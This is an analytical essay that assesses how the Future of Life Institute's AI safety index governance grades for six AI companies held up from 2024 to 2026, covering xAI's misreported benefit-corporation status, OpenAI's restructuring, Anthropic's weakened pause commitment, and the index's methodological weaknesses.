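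All of these changes demand little of the companies, and the index has had no visible effect on more demanding matters. Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at dangerous thresholds, according to reviewers cited by Axios in July 2026. The companies have also done little about the 2024 panel's call for outside checks. The 2026 panel found that almost no company obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. Illinois has since passed a law, SB 315, that requires independent audits, so if companies do start to accept such checks, it will be hard to attribute the change to the index.

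## How well the grades have held up

Readers can check a governance grade by verifying the facts behind it, seeing whether the structures that earned credit worked as intended, and comparing it with later grades. The index made a clear factual mistake about xAI.

### Was xAI a benefit corporation?

xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation about seven months before the index appeared. But FLI told reviewers in 2024 that xAI was a benefit corporation and that this gave Elon Musk a mandate to prioritise safety.

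xAI was formed as a Nevada corporation on 9 March 2023, according to SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a page from the state's online business register. It became a benefit corporation that April, then amended its charter in May 2024 to end that status, as the Future of Life Institute (FLI) acknowledged in its December 2025 edition. FLI took this from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST). LASST is not neutral, since it has filed a brief against xAI in a dispute over a California law on training data, as its *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) describes. But the finding concerns charter changes, which a company has to file with the state.

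xAI went on calling itself a benefit corporation. On 14 November 2024, while FLI was still gathering evidence, Musk's lawyers Marc Toberoff and Jaymie Parkkinen filed the *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024) against OpenAI. It describes xAI as "a public benefit corporation formed under the laws of Nevada". In a verified complaint, a party swears that the facts are true. xAI made the same claim in court in May 2025, and that month Fortune (2025) also listed it among the AI companies with this legal form.

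A careful reader in late 2024 would therefore have found a survey answer and a court filing that agreed but were both wrong. They agreed because both came from xAI's side. State records would have settled the question. FLI could also have asked for xAI's annual public benefit report. Nevada law required the company to publish one and to have an outsider assess its compliance, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*.

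FLI repeated the mistake in July 2025 and added another. It replaced xAI's real legal purpose with a line about advancing scientific discovery, which it later traced to an article that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had written. FLI corrected both errors that December.

The false entry probably made little difference in 2024, when xAI got an F anyway. It may have mattered more in July 2025, when xAI received a C- for governance and outscored OpenAI, 1.85 to 1.70. The panel cited xAI's supposed legal status but added that the company had not shown how this improved safety.

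The episode also shows that the status was a weak safeguard. Whoever controlled xAI could end it, and the public did not find out for at least a year.

### OpenAI's nonprofit kept control

OpenAI's restructuring turned out better than the 2024 panel had reason to expect. In December 2024 the company proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and release it from the nonprofit's control. Former employees and charities petitioned the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan, Fortune reported. In May 2025 the nonprofit said it would stay in charge, and OpenAI completed the restructuring that October.

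The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and it controls a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. According to the Future of Life Institute, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee still oversees safety practices across both. The foundation held shares worth about $130 billion at the time of the change and will receive more if the company reaches a certain valuation. In 2024, the nonprofit was entitled to any profits above the cap on investors' returns. The foundation is supposed to restrain OpenAI, but it now has a more immediate reason to want the company's valuation to rise.

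Delaware's attorney general said OpenAI had committed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security" (Delaware News, 2025). One of FLI's reviewers thought the result was "not optimal" but "far better than expected".

The nonprofit structure did offer some protection, but only with outside help. Attorneys general can act to protect a charity's purpose, so the petitioners could appeal to them. The ten indicators used in 2024 covered a company's internal governing bodies in some detail, but none covered who outside the company could enforce its mission.

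It is less clear how far the foundation can restrain decisions about particular models. The Future of Life Institute reported in its July 2026 edition that OpenAI's leadership could override the Safety Advisory Group. Reviewers also objected that OpenAI's updated safety framework let the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors.

Musk's lawsuit was not going to settle that question. He accused Sam Altman of breaking promises to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and the case went to trial in April 2026 (Fortune, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*, 2026). The judge refused to admit expert testimony on human extinction and said "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (The Star, *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print' about OpenAI becoming for-profit*, 2026).

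### Anthropic weakened its promise to pause

Anthropic received its C+ in large part for the care its founders took in designing its structure and for its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has since become weaker.

The structure depends on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which gains power over the board in stages, as set dates pass and the company raises money. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute repeated its summer description of these powers but did not list the directors the trustees had chosen. A list would have been more useful to reviewers, because a trust that has filled most of the seats offers much better protection than one that may fill them later. The trust's powers are also not guaranteed, because a large enough majority of stockholders can change the arrangement, although the required majority grows as the trust gains power.

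The change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a harder test of the grades. Anthropic had committed to pause development on its own if it approached certain dangerous thresholds without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced this with a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors were doing. One reviewer in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 edition wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

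In 2024, Anthropic could change the policy only with the approval of its board, which had to consult the trust. If the company still followed that procedure, the people meant to hold it to its safety commitments agreed to weaken one of the most important ones.

The trustees may have supported the change in good faith, since a company that stops alone could let less careful rivals take the lead. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, and DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. But FLI noted that these offers apply only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, all stop together on verifiable terms. Still, the main attraction of the trust was that people with no financial stake could hold Anthropic to a promise that might hurt its business, and that promise no longer requires the company to stop alone.

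Anthropic has kept another costly commitment. It refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. This is evidence that its leaders will sometimes give up revenue, but it doesn't show that they can see how customers use Claude. When Dario Amodei was asked about the model's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used it.

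Between December 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic's governance grade rose from B- to B and its safety frameworks grade rose from C+ to B-, even though the July edition criticised the company's retreat on pausing.

### xAI and the other three companies

xAI has been part of SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, since February 2026. Musk has testified that both are for-profit businesses, according to Piedmont Exedra, although that alone does not settle xAI's legal form, since a benefit corporation is also for-profit.

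Of the six grades from 2024, xAI's F has held up best. The 2024 panel gave that grade partly because the company had no internal board to review critical releases. In July 2026 reviewers found that xAI still had no advisory, audit or oversight body and had not defined who makes safety decisions. They called the thresholds in its safety framework "effectively non-binding".

A few facts about the other companies have changed:

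- **Google DeepMind** has effectively dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its safety framework, according to the 2026 panel.
- **Meta** has published a safety framework, where FLI had found no information about internal review of model releases in 2024. The framework gives the board no power over those releases, according to the 2026 panel.
- **Zhipu AI**, now Z.ai, reported an outside whistleblower service in 2024, but in 2026 FLI found no clear governance structure or whistleblowing channel there.

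### Do later panels agree?

These are the governance grades from all four editions, with scores in brackets. For July 2026 only the letters are shown.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.42) | A- (3.70) | B- (2.82) | B |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.43) | C- (1.70) | C+ (2.54) | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.68) | D (1.00) | C- (1.80) | C- |
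| Meta | D- (0.80) | D- (0.85) | D (1.28) | D+ |
| Zhipu AI / Z.ai | D (1.18) | D+ (1.35) | D (1.08) | F |
| xAI | F (0.57) | C- (1.85) | D (1.20) | F |

Anthropic came first in all four editions. In three of them, OpenAI and DeepMind took the next two places, ahead of the other three companies. In the July 2025 edition, xAI came second and DeepMind fell behind Zhipu AI.

Lobbying is the most likely explanation. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had cut the governance indicators from ten to five for that edition, and one of the five covered companies' lobbying on AI safety laws. FLI reported that reviewers gave this indicator a lot of weight. They credited Anthropic for partly endorsing California's SB 1047, noted Musk's support for the bill, and marked down OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta for lobbying against regulation.

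By December 2025 FLI had moved lobbying to another domain. Scores fell for the two companies that lobbying had helped, Anthropic by 0.88 and xAI by 0.65, and rose for the three it had hurt, OpenAI by 0.84, DeepMind by 0.80 and Meta by 0.43. OpenAI had also completed its restructuring, Google had described its whistleblowing policy, and FLI had corrected xAI's status. But it is very unlikely that all five companies had really changed in just the direction the new indicators favoured.

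The July 2025 scores may also rest on only two reviewers' grades. All seven governance scores in that edition, including DeepSeek's, are multiples of 0.05. The average of two letter grades is always a multiple of 0.05, but the average of four is one only about half the time, so the chance of all seven scores fitting the pattern with four reviewers is roughly 1 in 128. Three or five reviewers could not have produced xAI's 1.85. With two reviewers, if one changes a grade by a full letter, the company's score moves by half a point. FLI required at least three grades per domain in its next edition, and the December 2025 scores are consistent with five reviewers.

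The panel has also changed. Yoshua Bengio and Atoosa Kasirzadeh did not take part in July 2025, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT joined. Sharon Li and Yi Zeng joined in December, and Robert Trager, an expert on international governance at Oxford, joined in 2026. Of the original seven reviewers, only Tegan Maharaj, David Krueger, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell graded companies in the latest edition. Jessica Newman, whose work was closest to the governance domain, did not take part in it.

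But the 2024 and 2026 grades are hard to compare mainly because they cover different things. Three of the four remaining indicators are about whistleblowing, and the fourth is about company structure. Boards, executives, partnerships and internal review no longer have indicators of their own. Military work disappeared from the governance domain and returned in 2026 under current harms.

The December 2025 panel praised OpenAI for having the only public whistleblowing policy and DeepMind for the quality of the policy it had described to FLI. The July 2026 panel focused more on whether companies followed their policies, citing complaints of retaliation at DeepMind and Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement.

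Z.ai's fall from a D to an F is especially hard to interpret because it may reflect how little the company disclosed more than any decline in its governance. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation.

### Objections to the index

FLI campaigns on the subject it grades. When it released the July 2026 edition, its chair, Max Tegmark, said that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff", as Axios reported. FLI answers the charge of bias by saying that independent experts give the grades and that it publishes the evidence they see. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because FLI still chooses the experts, the indicators and the evidence.

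One indicator, included since December 2025, is hard to defend because it rewards companies for agreeing with FLI, which runs the index. It covers whether a company endorsed FLI's October 2025 statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. Reviewers gave Z.ai's leaders credit for signing. The indicator belongs to the information-sharing domain, so it does not affect governance grades.

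Critics could make a similar complaint about the choice of reviewers. FLI says it picked them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but several have taken public positions on the industry. Revanur runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk. These positions don't necessarily make their grades wrong, and reviewers employed by the companies would have a far worse conflict. FLI concedes that panelists' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments".

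The grades' reliance on what companies disclose is a more damaging problem. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that says little about them. Outsiders cannot check some claims, such as one company's statement to Euronews (2025) that it would "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities". But an outsider could check xAI's legal status, so FLI's general caveat does not excuse that mistake.

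FLI lets reviewers weigh the indicators as they like so that they can apply their own expertise, but acknowledges that this makes it harder to keep grades consistent between reviewers and domains. The effect of lobbying in July 2025 suggests that the problem is large. Readers could judge the consistency themselves if FLI published each reviewer's grades anonymously, but it keeps individual grades confidential.

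FLI has also described its method as "rather Western-centric", because it rewards self-governance and disclosure, which are less common among Chinese companies. In December 2025 it began giving reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation for each domain. According to the governance summary, China has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers. Three of the four governance indicators are now about whistleblowing, so the governance grade of Z.ai, a Chinese company, depends largely on something its government does not require.
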